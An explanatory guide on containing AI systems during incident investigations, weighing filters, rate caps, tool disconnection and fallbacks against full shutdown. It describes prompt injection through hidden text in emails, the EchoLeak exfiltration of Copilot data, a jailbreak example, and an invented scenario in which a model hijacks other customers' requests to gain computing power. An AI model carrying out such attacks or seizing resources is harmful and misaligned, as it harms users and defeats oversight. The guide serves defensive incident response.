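# Restricting an AI system during an incident investigation: input filters, access limits and the choice against full shutdown

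## What interim containment is and which parts of an AI system can be restricted

Interim containment means limiting harm from an AI system while staff investigate the cause of an incident. They can filter incoming requests, cap how much each person uses the system, disconnect some of its tools or send its traffic to another model. These restrictions are partial because some of the service keeps running. The alternative is shutdown, which removes all users' access to the affected model or service, whether for hours or permanently.

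Operators must choose between restricting an AI system and shutting it down while it is doing harm, the cause is unknown and people depend on it. Microsoft has done both. In 2016 it pulled Tay, an experimental Twitter bot that learned from the people who wrote to it, within 24 hours. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), a handbook from a software-security community, reports that trolls had fed the bot extremist material until it posted the same. When the chatbot in the Bing search engine began producing long, highly personal and odd replies in 2023, Microsoft left it running. Fortune (2024) reported that the company temporarily limited the length of conversations and had the bot refuse certain questions.

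### One request, from account to answer

What staff can restrict depends on which parts the service has. For example, an online shop might use an AI assistant to handle complaints, such as a customer asking for a refund because a parcel never came. The shop is the deployer because it runs a product on top of a model. The company that develops and serves the model is the provider.

The shop can block the account that sent the message, a group of accounts, or everyone outside an allowlist (a list of users or uses that keep access when everyone else loses it). Meta restricted a group in January 2026, when it temporarily withdrew teenagers' access to its chatbot characters (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, 2026). A provider often can't restrict access as precisely. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a framework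 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use those customers' products. The provider may see the whole shop as one account, so blocking it would cut off every shopper.

Staff can also limit use at the gateway, the software that admits requests and passes them on. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on prompts, on end users and on the number of applications that run on a model. OWASP recommends throttling or temporarily suspending accounts with an abnormal volume of queries, and counting tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) as well as requests. Caps reduce the harm per hour but not the harm in any one answer, so they work much better against an attack that needs thousands of queries, such as copying a model by querying it repeatedly, than against one that needs a single good reply.

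An input filter checks text before the model answers and can block, alter or reroute it. Some filters use a list of forbidden phrases, but many use a classifier, a model that scores text for a property such as being part of an attack. Filters look for attacks such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In OWASP's best-known example, early ChatGPT users got forbidden material by asking for it as a bedtime story in the style of a dead grandmother.

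If the message passes, the software gathers context for the model from memory (the earlier conversation or notes from previous ones) and from documents, in this case the shop's refund policy and an email from the courier. Engineers call fetching documents for the model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. (OWASP uses the term more broadly, to include hostile text that a user types, and calls the hidden kind "indirect".) Suppose the courier's email contains invisible text that tells the assistant to refund ten times the price. Blocking the customer's account is useless because the customer has done nothing wrong. An input filter that checks only the customer's message will also miss the attack, because the hostile text enters afterwards.

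The useful measure is to disconnect the source. For RAG systems, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends quarantining the data source. For systems with memory, it recommends resetting the memory, isolating sessions and purging the conversation history. Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations has a similar effect, because a short conversation leaves less earlier text to influence the next reply.

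At the model level, staff can switch to a fallback model, usually an older or less capable one. They can also stop customers from fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on their own data. CoSAI also lists lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. This makes answers more consistent between runs, which may help with erratic behaviour but seems unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

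The model may then call tools, which are functions that issue a refund, send an email or run code. A system that chains such calls together to pursue a goal is an agent. Bad text can lead to lost money or stolen data through these tools, but they are fairly easy to cut off. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling a suspicious plugin or integration immediately and says containment should be reversible. The shop could disable the refund tool, or require a clerk to approve each refund, and still let the assistant answer questions.

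Last, an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user or a tool. OWASP's account of the EchoLeak flaw shows how an attack can get all the way from input to output. Researchers at Aim Security found that a specially written email could evade Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompt injection classifiers and make the assistant put private data into a link. Copilot normally redacted links, but it missed the attackers' links because they used a less common notation. Microsoft patched the flaw, and OWASP reports no compromised customers.

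The provider and the deployer control different parts of this path. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, the servers that run it and standard guardrails, and deployers for prompts, context and filtering inside the application. The shop can disconnect the courier's mailbox in a minute, but the provider may not know that the mailbox exists. If the model is faulty, the provider can replace it, while the shop can only choose among the models on offer.

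Cutting any of these connections can also break something. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, draws on cases from the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents. Customers improvise, and the results can be worse than the attack. For example, stopping an agent can corrupt data in downstream systems, rolling back a model can break services that rely on it, and isolating a document store can take down production. Saul gives no counts, so how often this happens is unclear. The remedy is to write down beforehand, for each component, what the business uses it for, the containment options and the consequences of each.

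The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets the aim of isolating the smallest possible unit, so that everything unaffected keeps working. In one of its examples, a RAG system's data turns out to contain personal information. If the operators cannot find and isolate the file containing it, they may have to shut down the whole system, so engineers have to build in fine-grained containment before an incident.

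### Containment and repair

Security teams treat containment as one stage in a cycle: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication, recovery, and a review that feeds back into preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes what let the attacker in or would let the attacker return. Recovery returns the system to normal operation and confirms that it works.

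For the shop, disconnecting the courier's mailbox is containment rather than repair, because the assistant remains as susceptible to hidden instructions as before. Instructions hidden in a product review would work just as well as those in an email. Repair might mean retraining the model, or redesigning the assistant so that text from documents can never trigger a refund. Similarly, a filter that blocks one known jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who finds a wording the filter misses still gets the forbidden answer.

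The line between containment and eradication is not always clear. CoSAI lists rolling back to an earlier model under containment in its summary, but under eradication in its detailed table. Both placements are reasonable, because the technical act is the same and only the plan for it differs. A containment measure should have a removal date, because a rollback without one is a permanent solution that nobody has evaluated as permanent. Nelson and colleagues suggest sorting measures by duration: an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one due for removal within two weeks, or a permanent solution.

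The steps also do not follow a strict order. Microsoft's security team puts containment before investigation but has the two run in parallel. Some organisations delay containment to watch an attacker and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous, and want organisations to discuss it with their legal department first.

### Why the cause takes so long to find

In ordinary software, an engineer replays the input that caused the failure, traces the code, fixes the faulty line, and replays the input to confirm the fix. Microsoft points out that this method fails for AI, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer today may produce a harmless one tomorrow.

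Reproducing an intermittent fault can take hundreds of replays. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly grants a refund in one run out of a hundred. An engineer who replays the same request 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99 to the power of 100). It takes 299 replays to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. The engineer has to repeat them after each attempted repair, and they cover only one wording of one request. A few hundred replays would usually miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs, yet a service with a million requests a day would produce it about a hundred times daily.

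There may also be no single defect to find. Microsoft describes bad behaviour that emerges from the interaction of training data, fine-tuning choices, the user's context and retrieved documents. Investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one, and Microsoft advises building a process that can tolerate that ambiguity. Japan AISI adds that the parts of a system often belong to different companies. In one of its invented scenarios, an agent ships goods from a warehouse at night after reading a report with hidden instructions. The developer maintains that the model is normal, the company that supplied the system calls the command unexpected, and the investigation stalls. Japan AISI also attributes part of the difficulty to AI updating itself during operation. That is an overstatement for most deployed language models, whose parameters stay fixed between releases.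 However, their memory, documents and connected services do change, so the system under investigation may no longer be the one that failed.

Missing records make these problems worse. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so CoSAI considers it essential to keep the raw output along with the user's prompt, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and the settings. Many services keep little of this, often for good privacy reasons. Saul finds that customers commonly lack logs of prompts and answers, model versions and agents' decisions, and nobody can collect them later.

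Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, argues that every AI system needs a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan states what to do with the system in the meantime. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, and Brennen's slides present a guidebook that In-Q-Tel issued in 2024. The estimate of weeks is a practitioner's judgement and is not based on measured times. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery from ordinary cyber incidents also often takes weeks or months now, where it once took a day or two. The case for a plan depends only on the delay being long enough that somebody must decide how the system runs during it.

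A containment plan has to cover incidents that involve no attacker, because blocking hostile accounts does not help when the system misbehaves by itself. Brennen recounts that In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found 95% to be unintentional. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so the share is probably a poor guide to jailbreaks today.

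### Where the guidance comes from

Containment is much older than language models. The SANS Institute's *Incident Containment* (2003), a paper form for security teams, has a box to record whether the decision team approved removing the affected systems from the network, and a space for the reason if it did not. NIST's older incident guide gave criteria for measures short of disconnection. According to AWS's summary, these include the effect on service availability, whether the measure contains the incident partly or fully, and how long the measure will last.

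O'Brien and colleagues applied this approach to advanced AI models in 2023. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model was already in use, and they argued that testing before release would never catch everything. Their "deployment corrections" range from limits on particular users to full shutdown, and are part of a process adapted from NIST's 2012 guide. They were concerned with catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone cause a pandemic. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), made the corrections one layer in a wider set of defences.

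The later documents cover more routine incidents. OWASP published its guide in July 2025 for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. CoSAI's framework, published in October 2025, matches its measures to architectures. Japan AISI's book of January 2026 proposes an "AI Incident Response System" (AI-IRS), with criteria for how well operators can observe a system and how finely they can control it. The book is presented as a conceptual framework, with implementation guides to follow.

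NIST is still working out its own position. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two kinds of new guidance in *AI Incident Management*, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which actual incidents would justify any change to the general guide.

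### Copies that nobody can restrict

Every measure so far depends on someone controlling a point on the request's path. That control is lost when someone else has a copy of the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the original gateway or filters. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. Shutting down the original service doesn't affect the copies either. A leak or theft of the weights has the same effect as a deliberate release.

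The limit applies to the model, not to every product that uses it. If the shop runs an openly available model on its own servers, it can still block accounts, disconnect the mailbox and remove the refund tool. But neither the shop nor the model's developer can restrict the copies other people have downloaded. Those copies can also cause problems for services that do have working controls. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, one company's model leaks, and its new users develop attacks with it against a second company's model. The attacks defeat that model's filters faster than the second company can patch them.

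## Deciding between partial restriction and taking the service offline

Staff usually have to choose between partial restriction and shutdown before anyone knows the cause of the incident, and no common standard tells them where to draw the line. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which deals with AI systems that escape human control, finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The 2012 edition of the US guide, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, leaves that to each organisation, which should define acceptable risks beforehand. For an AI service, the decision can follow six questions, in this order:

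1. Is harm continuing?
2. Do staff know the path it takes through the system?
3. Can they close that path without closing the rest?
4. How bad is the worst case?
5. Who depends on the service?
6. Is there a fallback?

### Working through the questions

If the harm has already stopped, a shutdown may protect nobody. Suppose a thief copied the online shop's customer list last week, through a flaw that staff have since fixed. Taking the assistant offline today would not bring the list back. However, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that harm has stopped. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records an ordinary successful request. The paper's example of a typical incident is a team discovering that an attack on its assistant has been working for three weeks.

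Speed also matters, because losses can mount before staff have time to meet. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues cite this case to argue for automatic restrictions.

Staff can know the path from a request to the damage without knowing the cause. For example, if a shop's AI assistant follows an instruction in a courier's email to refund ten times the price, staff may see only that refunds are too large. They can still stop every wrong refund by disabling the refund tool, because all refunds go through it.

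Partial restriction is dangerous when the attack has a second path that nobody has noticed. NIST's current guide warns that a superficial check of other possible targets can let an incident continue on them indefinitely. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore want investigators to ask what the attacker could have reached, as well as what the attacker did. That means listing the documents the assistant could fetch, the tools it could call and the other systems that relied on its answers. If the shop's assistant can also send email, the same hidden text could be making it leak customers' addresses while staff watch only the refunds. If staff can't list what the attacker could have reached, they should treat the path as unknown.

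To close one path, a team needs a way to disable it separately from the rest of the service. Meghnagi and colleagues write that being able to revoke an agent's access to one connector within minutes, without redeploying the whole application, is the difference between "surgical containment and a ...". If the shop can disable its refund tool only by releasing new software, which takes six hours, it can shut the assistant down in the meantime and then reopen it without refunds. Shutdown and partial restriction are often consecutive stages of one response, as they were for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026.

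How bad the worst case is depends most on whether the damage can be undone. The shop can reclaim a refund or write it off, but it can't recall published addresses. NIST's 2012 guide grades incidents by how hard they are to recover from, and it lists sensitive data posted publicly as an example of its last grade, "not recoverable". Microsoft advises weighting severity by the system's field, the people affected and the nature of the content. For example, the same rate of wrong answers is more serious in a tool that calculates drug doses than in one that tracks parcels.

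The 2012 guide distinguishes between incidents that reduce efficiency, those that cut off a critical service for some users and those that cut it off for all users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider sort its customers before an incident into individual subscribers, businesses and safety-critical users, so that it knows whom to call first. These users might fall back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. The fallback must not share the fault, and it needs enough capacity to handle the work, since five clerks can't replace an assistant that handles 2,000 complaints an hour.

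Staff can decide many cases from these answers without arithmetic. If they can close the path and the damage is recoverable, they should restrict the service. If harm continues along an unknown path and the worst case is irreversible, they should shut the service down and move the most dependent users to the fallback. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a filter that catches most of an attack whose damage is serious but recoverable.

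### The available restrictions

O'Brien and colleagues divide a provider's options into five categories. The last column below adds the kind of harm that each suits.

| Category | Measures | Suits harm that |
|---|---|---|
| User limits | Block individuals or groups; keep access only for an allowlist | comes from certain accounts |
| Frequency limits | Cap prompts, tool calls, end users or applications | needs volume |
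| Capability limits | Shorten the text the model can process at once, reset sessions, stop fine-tuning, filter outputs, reduce autonomy | appears in recognisable outputs or long sessions |
| Use limits | Ban high-stakes uses, offer narrower versions, restrict tools | depends on what the model can touch |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review | none of the other measures can reach |

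Staff can combine these, for example by limiting most users while those on an allowlist keep full access. The list includes output filters but not input filters, although both are available in the accompanying scenarios. An emergency input filter fits best under capability limits.

Measures in the same category can differ greatly in speed and reversibility. Training a model to avoid a dangerous subject is also listed as a capability limit, but it takes too long for the first hours. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. In the shutdown category, staff can reverse a withdrawal but not the destruction of the model. Even mild limits can break a product. If the provider halves the amount of text the model accepts, any application that sends prompts over the new limit stops working.

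O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. In one of their examples, demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. After the meeting, only safety-critical users keep the model and everyone else gets the previous generation, so even a potential pandemic doesn't automatically lead to full shutdown.

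### Three invented incidents

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with scenarios. In one, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send its model each hour. Under the old limit, agents built on the model had to stop several minutes into each hour, and the new limit makes them practical. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. A separate network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips, and nobody knows who runs it.

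The company brings back the old limit for everyone except an allowlist of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. It also contacts safety-critical customers missing from the list to discuss fallbacks. It lifts the limit after identifying the culprits, which takes several months.

The cap works here because the harm depends on volume and the company knows which change made it possible. If the agents used to stop after six minutes, restoring the old limit cuts their running time by 90%. The attackers could recover some of that time by opening more accounts, which the scenario leaves out.

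In the leaked-model scenario, attackers stay ahead of a second company's filters, and the company takes its own model fully offline. Its monitoring automatically ejects the users it catches but misses many others, and the model gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for allowlisted customers and the outside experts who test its defences, but decides against this because the attackers could use the leaked model to break into allowlisted accounts and continue the attack from there. During the withdrawal, it moves safety-critical customers first, either to less capable systems or to human operators. It restores the model only after training its defences against a copy of the leaked one and testing the result.

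An allowlist limits which accounts can use the model but doesn't change its answers, so it protects only as long as the right people control the approved accounts. A rate cap would also have failed, because one answer about rabies is enough to cause harm.

In the third scenario, the trouble comes from the model rather than its users. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the model's replies have nothing to do with the question. An automatic rule, set to act when 3% of replies are unsatisfactory, cuts off everyone except a small allowlist. The allowlisted users keep getting irrelevant replies at the same rate, so the restriction has failed. By 5 a.m. the night team has found that the stray replies all concern biological data. The team leader then shuts the model down without waiting for senior managers, because of the level of risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause. The model turns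 out to have been hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power for a task.

All three scenarios are constructed, so they can't show how often each response would succeed. The third does suggest that it's useful to check within the first hours whether the people who still have access are still seeing the fault.

### A break-even calculation

CoSAI asks responders to consider the business impact of a containment measure, but neither it nor NIST's 2012 guide explains how to weigh that impact against the harm. When the harm can be measured in money, comparing costs is enough.

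Let *h* be the harm per hour if the service runs unrestricted, *s* the hourly cost of shutdown, *p* the hourly cost of the partial restriction, and *e* the share of the harm that the restriction stops. Shutdown stops all the harm and costs *s*. Partial restriction costs *p* plus the harm that still gets through, which is (1 − *e*)*h*. Partial restriction is therefore better when

*p* + (1 − *e*)*h* < *s*, or equivalently *e* > 1 − (*s* − *p*)/*h*.

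Suppose shutting down the shop's assistant costs $20,000 an hour in lost sales and overtime, and a filter costs $2,000 an hour because it wrongly turns some customers away. If the attack does $50,000 of harm an hour, the filter is cheaper than shutdown only if it stops more than 1 − 18,000/50,000, or 64%, of that harm. At $1,000,000 an hour, it must stop more than 98.2%. A filter that stops 95% is therefore cheaper than shutdown in the first case but not in the second, where it lets through $50,000 of harm an hour, more than twice the cost of shutdown.

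When the harm is small, the formula gives a negative number. At $10,000 an hour the result is −80%, so even a filter that stops nothing costs less than shutdown ($12,000 against $20,000). Leaving the service alone would cost only $10,000, so a restriction is better than doing nothing only if it stops more than *p*/*h* of the harm, here 20%. The table gives both thresholds.

| Unrestricted harm per hour | Share to stop to beat shutdown | Share to stop to beat doing nothing |
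|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | negative | over 100% |
| $10,000 | negative | 20% |
| $20,000 | 10% | 10% |
| $50,000 | 64% | 4% |
| $200,000 | 91% | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The thresholds are equal when the harm equals the loss from shutdown. Staff should compare the restriction with doing nothing if the harm is below that point, and with shutdown if it is above. In the first row, no restriction is worth imposing.

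*h* should include only harm that shutdown would prevent. If attackers already hold the stolen data, or can do the same damage with another company's model, that part of the harm continues either way. Some costs of shutdown are one-off, such as the loss of customers who leave for good, and these affect the threshold more when the investigation is short. Suppose they come to $240,000. Over a one-day investigation they add $10,000 to each hour's cost, and the threshold at $50,000 of harm falls from 64% to 44%. Over two weeks they add only about $700 an hour, and the threshold stays close to 64%.

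### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose each hour carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs a billion dollars. The expected harm is $100,000 an hour, and a restriction must stop 82% of it. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1,000 an hour, and doing nothing is the best option under the calculation. The chance of 100 hours without a disaster is 99% in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so staff can hardly tell the two apart by watching. Averages are also a poor guide when the loss would include many lives or the company itself, because nobody can make up for such a loss during the hours without a disaster.

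For such harms, the fourth question should override the formula, so that a plausible irreversible disaster leads to shutdown. People can imagine a disaster for almost any capable model, so this rule needs a standard of evidence to avoid keeping nearly all of them offline. One option is the demonstrable misuse that O'Brien and colleagues require in their pathogen example, but that evidence may arrive only after someone has the design.

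The other weak input is *e*, which staff rarely know in the first hours and which tends to fall as attackers adapt. A guess at the average is enough if the filter's effectiveness is unrelated to the size of the attack, but skilled attackers probably both do more harm and evade more filters. Suppose the attackers are equally likely to be amateurs or experts. Amateurs do $10,000 of harm an hour, and the filter stops 99% of it. Experts do $190,000, and the filter stops 75%. The averages are $100,000 of harm and 87% effectiveness, which is above the required 82%. However, the expected cost of using the filter is $25,800 an hour, against $20,000 for shutdown, because nearly all the harm comes from the experts. Staff should calculate the cost for each type of attacker separately and then average the costs.

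### Too much shutdown or too little

Japan AISI is mainly worried that companies will shut down too much. Its AI-IRS framework has two criteria, observability and controllability, which combine to give four quadrants.

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: staff contain the fault and recover quickly | Limited control: staff recognise the fault but can't intervene |
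| **Unobservable** | Limited observation: staff can't find the cause and take excessive measures | Unmanaged: the most dangerous situation |

In one of Japan AISI's hypothetical cases, a call centre's AI assistant starts telling every customer that returns are free, because someone has planted an instruction in its FAQ list. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer and the company that fine-tuned it both report nothing abnormal, so the call centre suspends its use of AI, and its managers conclude that they should limit the technology. In a better version of the case, monitoring detects the altered text and the system switches to a backup list without interrupting the service.

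The case for shutdown starts from the same lack of knowledge. If staff can't see what a system is doing, they can't tell where else it is causing harm, and some of the damage may be permanent. On this view, suspending the call centre's assistant at 2 p.m. was reasonable, because the false promises were continuing and nobody knew their source. The long retreat from AI afterwards looks excessive, though.

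The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Japan AISI's argument is mostly about engineering before an incident, and it doesn't justify keeping a harmful system running when staff lack good monitoring. Its examples are also commercial losses, and a company can absorb the loss from a few thousand mistaken returns, while O'Brien and colleagues are concerned with pandemics. Better monitoring may not always reduce shutdowns, since it can reveal that an incident is wider than anyone thought. Japan AISI doesn't report how many real suspensions proved unnecessary, so it is unknown how common they are.

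The two sides also affect how much of the decision to automate. Japan AISI proposes an AI system, the "Incident Judge", that would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest sufficient containment. It is still a concept, and CoSAI warns that attackers can also target AI tools for analysing incidents. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and distinguishes accidents from cases where a system actively resists control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that act at once and reset easily, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. When a system resists control, people should authorise each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automating the most drastic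 measures, such as cutting off power grids, because acting on a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary incidents, which are far smaller. If a false alarm disables the refund tool for ten minutes, it does the shop little harm, so software can disable the tool automatically. Mistakenly taking down a model used by hospitals could hurt people, so a person should normally confirm the shutdown first, unless the possible harm from leaving the model running is both faster and worse than the harm from the outage.

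### What shutdown costs, and who pays

Much of the harm from a shutdown falls on people outside the company. When a provider withdraws a model, applications built on it may stop working, and their users may not know which model they relied on. O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdown to have more severe effects than targeted restrictions, and warn that in certain industries these could include deaths or significant economic harm. They infer this from how people use the models and give no measurements. They list the concrete consequences of withdrawing a model as a question for future research.

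Shutdowns soon after launch are a poor guide to how disruptive it is to take an established service offline. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made up facts, after three days. Few products can have depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use. Delay makes this worse, because more products come to depend on the model in the meantime.

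Fallbacks reduce the damage from taking a service offline, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require them, especially where an interruption could be dangerous. They concede that some deployers will ignore the requirement or build inadequate backups. In a few areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, they consider it safer to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

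A good fallback also strengthens the case for shutdown. If trained clerks reduce the shop's shutdown cost from $20,000 to $8,000 an hour, a filter must stop 88% of a $50,000 harm, instead of 64%, to be the better choice. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about national infrastructure, arguing that officials are more likely to order a necessary emergency shutdown if they know the harm it does will be manageable.

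A company may have reason to avoid shutdown even when shutdown is best overall, because it bears the cost of the outage while much of the harm from leaving the model on may fall on strangers. During an outage it loses revenue, some customers move to competitors, and others may sue if their contracts don't allow the interruption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack does $50,000 of harm an hour, of which the company bears $10,000, and a weak filter stops 30% of it. With the earlier costs of $2,000 an hour for the filter and $20,000 for shutdown, the company loses $9,000 an hour if it uses the filter, $10,000 if it does nothing and $20,000 if it shuts down, so it chooses the filter. Counting everyone's losses, the filter costs $37,000 an hour and shutdown $20,000.

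Competition also discourages shutdown, because a cautious company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a rival whose model has the same flaw. The company may also expect openly available models to reach the same capability soon, so that withdrawing its own would delay access to that capability only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies agree on refunds before deployment and exempt emergencies from uptime guarantees, so that they aren't under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest that companies pool their losses from shutdowns, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules on membership and payouts to prevent free-riding.

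## Authority, evidence and legal notice before the system is changed

Someone on duty needs the authority to order a restriction and the technical access to carry it out. Before making the change, staff must also copy any evidence it would destroy and sometimes inform a regulator. Harm may continue in the meantime, so a company should settle as much of this as possible before any incident.

### Who decides, and how fast

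CoSAI makes the incident commander, who runs the response, accountable for the decision to take a model offline. The commander consults legal and compliance staff and informs communications staff, and an engineer carries out the decision. The engineer is accountable for the technical investigation and consults the commander on it. Separating the two jobs seems sensible, because an engineer busy looking for the fault is badly placed to judge how long customers can go without the service.

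CoSAI offers this division as an example to adapt. It has no entry for anything milder than taking the model offline, so a company that copies it unchanged has no rule for who may switch off a single tool. OWASP gives the decision on a rollback or kill switch to a different person, the "model governance lead", who also checks the model's documentation and versions. A company that borrows from both guides could end up with two people who each expect the other to decide. It should name one person to make the decision, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

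Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* includes a test of whether staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. Suitable actions include blocking known bad inputs, turning on content filters and restricting access. A company can pass the test and still decide that a particular incident needs no restriction, because the test is about whether staff are able to act.

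OWASP's sample targets for a critical incident are stricter. They allow 15 minutes for initial containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Four hours is plausible if staff can return to a verified earlier version, but too short if the cause takes weeks to find.

The 60 minutes start at declaration, which may come long after the harm begins. Suppose the online shop's assistant starts overpaying refunds at 1 a.m., the commander declares an incident at 6.30, and an engineer disables the refund tool at 7.15. The shop passes Microsoft's test with 15 minutes to spare. But at $50,000 an hour it has lost $312,500, only $37,500 of it after the declaration. Anyone judging the response should therefore ask how long the declaration took and whether the night engineer was allowed to make it, both of which a timed drill at 3 a.m. would test.

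### Actions to authorise in advance

CoSAI and OWASP leave each organisation to set the exact limits of advance authorisation. The main considerations are how easily staff can reverse an action and how many people it affects. The table applies these considerations to common restrictions.

| Action | Who should be able to start it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block one reply that appears to contain a password | Software | The text is harmless, such as a sample password in a manual |
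| Suspend one account | Software, which alerts the on-call engineer | The account serves thousands of innocent people |
| Disable one tool or data source | On-call engineer, or software if staff can do the work by hand | Tasks stop halfway |
| Filter everyone's requests | On-call engineer, for a few hours at most | Legitimate requests fail across the whole service |
| Reset memory or roll back the model | Incident commander, after copying the evidence | Evidence disappears and connected services break |
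| Take the model offline | Incident commander, after consulting legal staff | People who depend on the service lose it |

The commander should also be able to skip the legal consultation when lives are at risk. A company can do most of that consultation beforehand by having lawyers approve the circumstances in which the commander may act without consulting them.

Automatic rules act quickly, but they can miss attackers and block innocent users. In one of OWASP's examples, software suspends an API key, the credential a program uses to reach the model, after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address within ten minutes. An attacker with 200 addresses could make 10,000 failed attempts every ten minutes without triggering the rule. If the provider sees all the shop's traffic as coming from one server, a single malicious shopper could also get the whole shop suspended by typing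 forbidden requests into its assistant. A provider should therefore ask deployers to pass on a separate, anonymous identifier for each user, and apply the rule to that.

Another of OWASP's rules applies when abnormal processor load coincides with unusual outgoing traffic. The software isolates the affected part of the service, terminates the process and blocks suspicious connections. Terminating the process can erase its working memory, so it would be better to isolate the process, copy its memory and only then terminate it.

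Giving an engineer emergency powers in advance carries a different risk, because the engineer can misjudge the situation or lose control of the account that holds those powers. A company can limit the damage by authorising only specific actions for a fixed time. For example, the on-call engineer might be allowed to disable the refund tool for four hours, after which the commander must renew or lift the restriction.

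### Providers, deployers and their contracts

CoSAI makes deployers responsible for detecting incidents in their applications, so they may notice a faulty model before the provider does. Until the provider responds, a deployer can protect its customers by disabling the feature that uses the model. A provider that restricts a model overnight may also break a deployer's product while the deployer's staff are asleep.

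Contracts should therefore cover sudden restriction explicitly. A useful clause lets the provider suspend an account, a feature or the whole model without advance notice when it reasonably suspects serious harm. It also states whom the provider will tell and how soon, and exempts these suspensions from uptime guarantees, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The contract should require both sides to preserve their logs and share the relevant parts, since neither has the whole record.

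OWASP recommends agreeing with business customers on whom to notify, under what conditions and how quickly. It also suggests that large companies make agreements with cloud providers to quickly isolate a model or suspend its computing quota. Such agreements matter to a company that rents its servers and can't isolate them itself.

If the provider has a broad right to suspend the system, deployers bear the losses from a false alarm. One compromise is to let the provider act at once but require it to give reasons within 24 hours and lift the restriction if it has none. Contracts should also cover restrictions imposed by governments, such as those the US government imposed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

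### What to copy first

Microsoft puts containment before investigation, while CoSAI wants staff to make forensic copies before containment. If copying takes five minutes, staff can do both with little loss. But suppose the shop's document store holds two terabytes and copies at 500 megabytes a second. Copying would take 67 minutes, and an attack that does $50,000 of harm an hour would do about $56,000 of harm in that time.

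In that case, staff should start with a measure that leaves the evidence intact. For example, they can disconnect the document store so the model can't read it, then copy it. Blocking an account or disabling a tool also leaves most evidence in place. Resetting memory, purging conversations or replacing the model can destroy evidence, so staff should make a copy first unless the danger is extreme.

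A workable order starts with whatever would disappear soonest:

1. Suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs and sessions.
2. Save the assistant's memory and any conversations in progress. A restart may erase them.
3. Export the users' prompts and the model's raw outputs, with times, accounts and session identifiers. The raw output matters because an output filter may have changed what the user saw.
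4. Save the system prompt, the settings, and the versions of the model and its filters. A provider can keep a copy of the weights. A deployer that uses a hosted model has to record the version and ask the provider to preserve it.
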